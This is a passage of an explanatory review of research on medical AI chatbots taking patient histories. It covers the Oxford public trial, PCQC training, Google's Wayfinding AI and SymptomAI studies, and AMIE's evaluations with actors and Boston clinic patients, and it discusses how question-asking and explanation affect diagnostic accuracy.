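Part of PCQC's gain may come from better answering rather than better questions, because the model trained on thousands of similar cases. Cao and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-8B model got 45.2% of the MedQA cases right from the initial information and 46.0% when it could ask questions. After PCQC training, it got 62.5% right. To help separate the two effects, researchers could make the trained model answer without asking anything, and give its finished interviews to the untrained model for a diagnosis.

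More questions seem to help on other tests. On MAQuE, *Doctor-R1*'s accuracy was 36% after one turn, 58% after five and 60% after ten. A model trained with PCQC might ask more questions there, or it might still stop after one or two, as it learned to do in training.

The most direct evidence would come from groups of patients who have the same opening complaint but different diagnoses, as in MT-InfoSeek. If the boy's mother had HIV in one version and his thymus was normal in another, a model that relied on typical patterns would get some versions wrong, while one that had learned to take a history would ask enough questions to tell them apart, even when that took more than two.

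## The Oxford trial: members of the public talking to chatbots

PCQC and the other training methods train models with simulated patients, which answer questions and leave the conclusion to the doctor model. People who consult a chatbot at home choose what to mention and decide what to do afterwards. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such consultations work with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. The team, led from the University of Oxford, ran the trial between August and October 2024 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

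### Ten scenarios and two questions

Each participant received up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. One of them, shortened and reworded, runs like this:

> You are a 20-year-old engineering student. On Friday night, at the cinema with friends, you suddenly got a terrible headache. Your neck is stiff and you can't stand the light. You have no long-term illnesses.

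Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and their combined lists became the answer key. An answer counted as correct if at least one named condition was in the key.

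The team randomly assigned participants to four groups and collected 600 answers from each. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it replies. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

### What the models knew and what people concluded

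Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Results (%), from Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant names a relevant condition | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
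| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2 | Under 44.2 | Under 44.2 |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but in every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of participants' answers did. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct, about 47% of the control group's would be.

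The groups did not differ measurably in how well they chose the level of care. Across all four, 43.0% of the answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Bean and colleagues write on a university webpage that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment", which is true for naming a condition but not for choosing care. Choosing care is arguably more important, because the student with the headache doesn't need to know the name of the disease if he gets to hospital in time.

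The models themselves chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so even a perfect conversation could not have helped users much with that choice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports a similar problem in a newer product, OpenAI's consumer health tool, which recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, although that test involved no human users.

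### Failing to ask and failing to explain

On average, a relevant condition came up in 68.6% of conversations, about 26 points below the models' score when tested alone. The rate in participants' answers was at least another 34 points lower.

Missing information explains part of the first drop. The team closely read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, but the other nine did not. One user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would routinely ask about.

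Two users with the headache scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that user to the emergency room. It told the other that the cause might be a migraine or tension headache and recommended resting in a dark room, according to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Asking how the headache began might have prevented this mistake. But GPT-4o also misjudged the facts it had, because the symptoms both users described can be signs of meningitis even when the headache doesn't start suddenly.

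Missing facts probably don't explain all of the 26 points. When the models worked alone, the team asked them directly for relevant conditions. Participants could ask whatever they liked, and several mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. A chatbot can answer such a question without naming the right disease, even if the user has told it all the symptoms.

The second drop happened mostly because the chatbots failed to explain their suggestions. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants' final answers named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. One participant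 explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A rough calculation shows how much better questions alone could have achieved. Participants named a relevant condition about half as often as one came up in conversation. Suppose better questions had raised the chatbots' rate from 68.6% to 94.9%, and this ratio had stayed the same:

94.9% × (34.5 / 68.6) ≈ 48%

That is about the level of the control group. If participants had instead recognized every relevant condition the chatbots mentioned, 68.6% would have named one, even without better questions from the chatbots. Explaining therefore seems to have been a larger problem than asking, although the two may affect each other. A chatbot with more information can leave out wrong suggestions and explain the right one with more confidence.

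In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), the American Academy of Family Physicians drew a narrower lesson from the trial, that chatbots must get much better at asking the right questions. A German trial by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), suggests that better questions would not be enough. Its 600 participants chose a level of care for a written case, read advice on it and chose again. The researchers had obtained the advice themselves, so participants could not leave out any details of the case.

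After reading advice from Ada, an app that asks about symptoms, participants' accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT's advice, it stayed about the same (54.8% before and 54.2% after), even though ChatGPT had received the entire case. ChatGPT's advice may have been both less accurate and less convincing than Ada's, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the quality of the explanation. But it shows that users don't necessarily make better decisions when a chatbot has all the facts.

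### Exam scores and simulated users

Bean and colleagues tested whether two common kinds of benchmark would have predicted these results. First, they gave the models 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of its users who named a relevant condition. In several combinations, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions, while fewer than 20% of its users named a relevant condition. Across scenarios, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results.

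The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. Some scenarios had few matching exam questions, such as six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain. A question that mentions a disease may be about its treatment, which the trial did not cover. The trial also tested only three models, too few to show whether chatbots with higher exam scores generally help people more.

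For the second comparison, GPT-4o played the participant, using a prompt adapted from CRAFT-MD's patient simulator. It read the scenario, talked to one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. The team ran each combination of chatbot and scenario ten times, for 300 conversations in total.

The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, much better than real people did. They were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did. The Oxford trial used a single prompt for the simulated users, and different personas, like those in MedRoundsQA, might have added some variety.

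The team fitted a straight line to each chatbot's results to test whether simulated users at least found the same scenarios difficult as real people did. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people also scored 10 points higher, on average.

| Slope, with margin of error, from Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
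|---|---|---|---|
| Right level of care | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Relevant condition | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The margins of error are wide because each line is based on only ten scenarios, but none of them reaches 1. The simulated results for naming a condition had no visible relationship with the real ones.

This is a serious warning for benchmarks that use simulated patients, though it applies to some more than others. In the Oxford simulation, GPT-4o had to judge the chatbot's advice as well as describe symptoms. It was prompted to act as someone without medical knowledge but could still draw on its training, and it had named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when working alone. Part of its advantage over real people therefore probably came from recognizing good advice. In MediQ and MedRoundsQA, the simulator only answers questions, and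 the Oxford comparison does not show how closely such answers resemble a real patient's.

### Acted symptoms and older models

The participants weren't ill, and the team paid them £2.25 each. A person with a real headache has more reason to read the chatbot's reply carefully, but may be too frightened or in too much pain to do so. Real patients can also answer questions about their symptoms that a written scenario doesn't cover, but the participants had all the relevant facts in plain language, which should have made them easier to pass on. These effects could have raised or lowered the scores, but they applied to the control group too, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

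The choice of scenarios may have favored the control group. Bean and colleagues used common conditions, which people may recognize or easily find with a search engine, and they acknowledge that results could differ for rarer diseases.

A bigger limitation is that all three models are now several generations old. The team also did not instruct them to take a history. The trial therefore measured how well people did with ordinary 2024 chatbots, not with a system designed to interview them.

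Newer chatbots do not necessarily ask questions before giving advice either. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, sent scripted patient messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything. One scripted patient described vomiting and possible food poisoning, and only later mentioned having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, a potentially deadly combination. None of the three models asked about long-term illnesses or medicines in its first reply.

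A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the number of replies with premature advice from nine to zero. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines straight away. The test was small and had no human users, but it suggests that getting a model to ask questions before giving advice is easier than getting it to ask the decisive question.

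### Chatbots that ask first

*Towards Better Health Conversations* describes Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that a Google team built to ask for missing details. In the main test, 130 people discussed their own health questions with it and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it was based on. Gemini's first reply contained no question in 90.1% of the conversations that participants shared, compared with 4.2% for Wayfinding AI. Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The study did not measure whether participants reached correct conclusions.

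An earlier version of the chatbot often put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions or didn't think they needed to answer, and one took them to be rhetorical. Simulated patients would be unlikely to expose this problem. The team later moved the chatbot's answers to a separate column so that its questions stood out.

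In *SymptomAI*, a much larger Google trial that measured accuracy, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Participants described their own symptoms. In one version, the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. The other four interviewed the user before producing a final list of possible diagnoses. The team could check the lists only for the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. A list counted as correct if that diagnosis was among its first five.

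Accuracy was 27.57% higher on average with the interviewing versions, but the paper does not specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The interviewing versions were right about 75% of the time, so the ordinary version's accuracy would be about 59% if the increase is relative and 47% if it is in percentage points. Either would be a large improvement from changing only the instructions.

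Two of the interviewing versions covered standard topics, such as when the symptoms began and how severe they were. They scored 77.5%, while the two that chose their own questions scored 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. For everyday complaints, covering the standard topics may therefore matter more than choosing each question well, the skill that MedClarify and PCQC try to improve.

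The reported diagnoses may contain errors, and some participants had already been diagnosed when they started the conversation, which could have influenced how they described their symptoms. More importantly for comparison with the Oxford trial, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it. They attribute the poor Oxford results largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users, but that does not explain why users left out relevant conditions that the chatbots had mentioned.

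An October 2026 trial of 802 US adults, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compared a chatbot that gathers information before a doctor's appointment with a minimally prompted one based on the same model. Both clinicians and users rated the information-gathering chatbot higher. However, clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated with users' ratings, so a user may not find a conversation helpful even if a clinician rates it highly.

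None of these three Google studies measured whether people made better decisions after talking to a chatbot that asks questions first. A Chinese trial measured people's decisions, but it used ordinary DeepSeek models. It enrolled 6,360 participants, who read a written case, gave a diagnosis and chose a level of care, then answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial ended in July 2025, but the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) lists no results.

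## AMIE: interviews with actors and then with clinic patients

Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to interview patients, unlike the ordinary chatbots that the public used unsupervised in the Oxford trial. Researchers tested it first with actors playing patients and later with people who had booked a visit to a Boston clinic. The first study used a version trained on simulated consultations, while the second used a version that was a general Gemini model with detailed instructions.

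### Learning from a critic that has the diagnosis

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained PaLM 2, an older Google language model, on medical questions, clinical notes and 89,027 transcripts of real visits to doctors. Real transcripts contain slang and interruptions, and they cover a limited range of diseases. The team therefore added simulated consultations, in which copies of AMIE played every part:

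1. AMIE writes a patient case for a given disease, using passages from a web search.
2. One copy plays the patient and another plays the doctor. A third decides when the conversation has ended.
3. A fourth copy, the critic, has the correct diagnosis and comments on the doctor's replies.
4. The copy playing the doctor interviews the same patient again from the beginning, with the comments and its earlier conversation available. This happens twice.
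5. A program discards consultations that failed to reach an accurate diagnosis. AMIE trains on the rest, and the new version starts the next round.

Each round produced 11,686 consultations about 5,230 diseases. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists the critic's four criteria, two of which concern questions. The doctor should ask only one or two questions at a time without repeating itself, and should ask enough to find at least two likely diagnoses before narrowing them down.

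The critic can therefore give feedback on a single question, which an outcome reward cannot do. But the critic already knows the diagnosis, and the copy of the model playing the doctor has already interviewed the same patient. Some of the revised questions may therefore be more targeted than any doctor could ask a new patient. A model trained to imitate them could learn to ask targeted questions before anything in the conversation justifies them.

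An automatic rater ranked the revised consultations above the first attempts, based on how well the doctor addressed concerns, checked understanding, showed empathy and looked after the patient's welfare. These criteria don't measure whether the doctor asked the right questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the critic improved the questions.

### Three steps before each reply

AMIE also works through three steps every time the patient writes something. Suppose a man writes that he has been coughing up blood.

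1. **Analysis.** AMIE summarizes the facts so far, lists possible diagnoses, notes what is missing, and rates its confidence and the urgency. Here the list might include lung cancer and bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways), and the missing facts might include whether he smokes.
2. **Draft.** It writes a reply that asks for the missing facts. If necessary, it recommends going to an emergency room, and if it is confident enough, it presents its list of diagnoses.
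3. **Revision.** It corrects mistakes about the patient, removes repetition and checks the tone.

In MediQ, having the model write a reason for its confidence also seemed to lead to better questions. AMIE relies on its language model's judgment to choose questions, whereas MedClarify calculates how much each one would reduce uncertainty.

### The comparison with 20 doctors

The test resembled the practical exams that medical students sit. Tu and colleagues used 20 trained actors, 20 primary care doctors with a median of seven years' experience after training, and 159 scenarios from India, Canada and the United Kingdom. For each scenario, an actor had two text conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with a doctor and one with AMIE, in random order and without being told which was which. AMIE and the doctor then each submitted a ranked list of three to ten diagnoses, and three specialists judged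 every case.

AMIE's lists contained the right diagnosis significantly more often than the doctors' lists, whether the specialists counted only the first entry or up to ten. Counting more entries favored AMIE, because it always gave ten diagnoses and the doctors gave 5.36 on average. But list length cannot explain its lead on the first entry, and a lead that large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time if the two were equally accurate.

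Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 qualities, and actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The 30 included how well it asked about the main complaint, symptoms elsewhere in the body, past illnesses, family history and medicines. The specialists' ratings did not differ significantly on the other two qualities, which were the advice on whether the patient needed to be seen in person or by video and the absence of made-up statements.

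The doctors were at a disadvantage, because few doctors hold whole consultations by text and the ones in the study had only two practice sessions. AMIE's replies were also longer and better organized, which may have made its interviews look more thorough than they were.

### Better at interpreting, equal at asking

To find out why AMIE outperformed the doctors, the team gave it the doctors' transcripts and asked for its own diagnoses. An LLM judge graded the results.

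| Who interviewed the patient | Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Doctor | Lowest |
| Doctor | AMIE | Significantly higher |
| AMIE | AMIE | About the same as with the doctor's interview |

AMIE did about as well with the doctors' interviews as with its own, so its advantage came from interpreting the answers. The two sets of interviews also had similar numbers of turns, and patients wrote about as much in each. When the team cut the conversations short at various points, neither side's questions were more useful at any length. AMIE and the doctors had both usually collected the information AMIE needed within the first ten turns.

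Specialists thought AMIE took better histories, but those histories did not lead to better diagnoses. The same was true of ALFA's most highly rated questions. Some of AMIE's extra thoroughness may have been stylistic, and some may have served purposes other than diagnosis, such as checking for medicines that would make a treatment unsafe.

The test may also be too easy to reveal a difference in the quality of the questions. If AMIE can diagnose most of these patients from a few facts, it will do nearly as well with a mediocre interview as with an excellent one. Giving AMIE's interviews to the doctors would have been a useful fourth combination, since a reader who needs more help might benefit more from good questions.

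In *Hx2Dx*, by contrast, several models improved greatly when given another model's interviews, but those interviews included ordering tests, which gave the models more ways to miss something. AMIE was also compared with experienced doctors rather than weaker models. The doctors it equaled at asking questions were typing in an unfamiliar format, and they might ask better questions in person.

The actors may have described their symptoms more clearly than most patients would. In a separate test with simulated patients, AMIE handled many personalities but diagnosed less accurately when the patient had poor English. Only ten of the 159 scenarios mainly described people with no worrying new diagnosis, although much of primary care is ruling out disease.

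Later studies with simulated patients changed the format. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), also published in *Nature*, actors made three text visits about two days apart, with new information emerging each time. This adds questions about what has changed since the last visit, which single consultations leave out. Google has also tried AMIE in simulated video consultations, according to Palepu's *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (2026).

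### Real patients before a clinic visit

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from March 2026, describes the first clinic study of AMIE, which *The Lancet* published that October. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic talked to AMIE by text up to five days before their visits. AMIE took a history and suggested diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. The analysis covers the 98 patients who kept their appointments.

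This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning, and the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations. Its results therefore suggest that a general model from 2025 could take a good history with the right instructions, but they are not evidence for the earlier training with a critic. AMIE's instructions made it keep a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts. Before giving its assessment, it also summarized the history and invited the patient to correct it, a step that MediQ's doctor model lacks.

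Two more patients had to leave the study during their conversations because their real concerns involved pregnancy or mental health, which the study excluded. In both cases, the clinic's records gave a different reason for the visit. Interactive benchmarks usually treat the opening complaint as correct, but with real patients the complaint itself may need checking.

### No safety stops, but a few corrections

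A physician watched every conversation through a shared screen. The physicians had instructions to step in if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI or a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They did not stop any of the 100 conversations on these grounds. That is encouraging, but 100 is a small number for detecting rare dangers. If 3% of such conversations called for a stop, a run of 100 without one would still occur about 5% of the time:

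0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

According to the preprint, the supervising physicians added something three times. Once, a physician corrected AMIE, which had mistaken a past operation for a future one. Another time, a physician explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third case, a physician asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency, which suggests that AMIE had left an important question unsettled. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version, reports that physicians corrected or added something in up to six conversations.

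The clinic had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognize a real emergency.

### How good were the histories?

Eight physicians rated the conversations afterwards, with three reading each one. The table shows their median ratings for the parts of the history.

| Ratings of 98 conversations, from Brodeur and colleagues | Very favorable | Favorable | Neutral | Unfavorable or very unfavorable | Not rated or not applicable |
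|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | 97 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Symptoms elsewhere in the body | 96 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Past illnesses | 83 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medicines | 81 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Family history | 43 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 43 |

AMIE was best at exploring the current problem and slightly weaker on the patient's background. Most of the missing ratings for family history come from the 43 cases in which the physicians considered it acceptable to leave the topic out. But the raters knew they were judging an AI and had no doctors' interviews to compare it with. Brodeur and colleagues do not report checking the conversations against patients' medical records for important facts that AMIE failed to ask about.

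The doctors who saw the patients returned 60 surveys. In 16, they reported that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. In the other 44, they called it helpful 33 times and unhelpful four times, and 25 times they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. Ten doctors also gave interviews. They compared AMIE's histories to those of a third-year medical student and said they could spend the visit checking facts instead of collecting them. Some found it inefficient to read the material separately from their usual preparation.

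The 20 patients who gave interviews liked the detailed questions, preferred them to the usual checklist, and said the conversation helped them organize their thoughts. Patients overall were less enthusiastic than the physicians who rated the same conversations. Fewer than half agreed that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Distrust could make the medical history less complete, because patients may choose not to answer even good questions fully.

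### Suggested diagnoses and misplaced confidence

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's record. AMIE's first suggestion matched that diagnosis in 55 of 98 cases (56%). The diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 73 cases (about 75%) and among its first seven in 88 (90%). A very close diagnosis counted as a match.

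These figures may be somewhat too high, because the doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnoses. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced the answer it was graded against. AMIE tended to be more accurate for those patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, though the 52 patients' illnesses may have been easier to recognize.

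In a blinded comparison, raters considered AMIE's list and the doctor's equally good in 67 cases, preferred the doctor's in 18 and AMIE's in 13. The doctors' treatment and testing plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison is weak evidence of who asks better questions, because the doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's interview as well as their own.

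We can learn more about AMIE's questioning from its internal notes. The researchers extracted its list of diagnoses and their stated probabilities after every turn, then compared the 55 conversations in which its first-listed diagnosis was right with the other 43. In those 55, the list was already more accurate after the first turn and improved as AMIE asked more questions. The list was about as accurate at the end as at the start in the other 43. Yet AMIE's confidence rose in both groups, and its uncertainty, measured by entropy, fell by a similar amount.

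A system that stops asking questions when its confidence is high would therefore have stopped in much the same way whether its diagnosis was right or wrong. A reward for reducing entropy, like the one Murphy and Saenz tested, would also have been about equal in both cases. Brodeur and colleagues compare the pattern to doctors who settle on a diagnosis too early. That is plausible, but some of the 43 patients may have had conditions that could not be identified without an examination or a test.

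### What a study without a comparison group leaves open

Every patient in the study talked to AMIE, so the study cannot show whether the conversation led to better diagnoses, shorter visits or better care than usual. Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The support for that title comes from what patients and doctors said, not from a comparison with ordinary visits.

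The study also took place at a single hospital's clinic, and participants had to have a laptop or desktop computer and speak English as their primary language. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. The supervisors noticed that older patients often took much longer, because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe. A thorough interview may therefore be hardest to complete with these older patients, who need it most.

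Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the research, and many of the authors work for Google. Patients knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them more cooperative and more generous in their ratings. A randomized trial could give some doctors the patient history AMIE collected and others an ordinary intake form, then compare what they missed.
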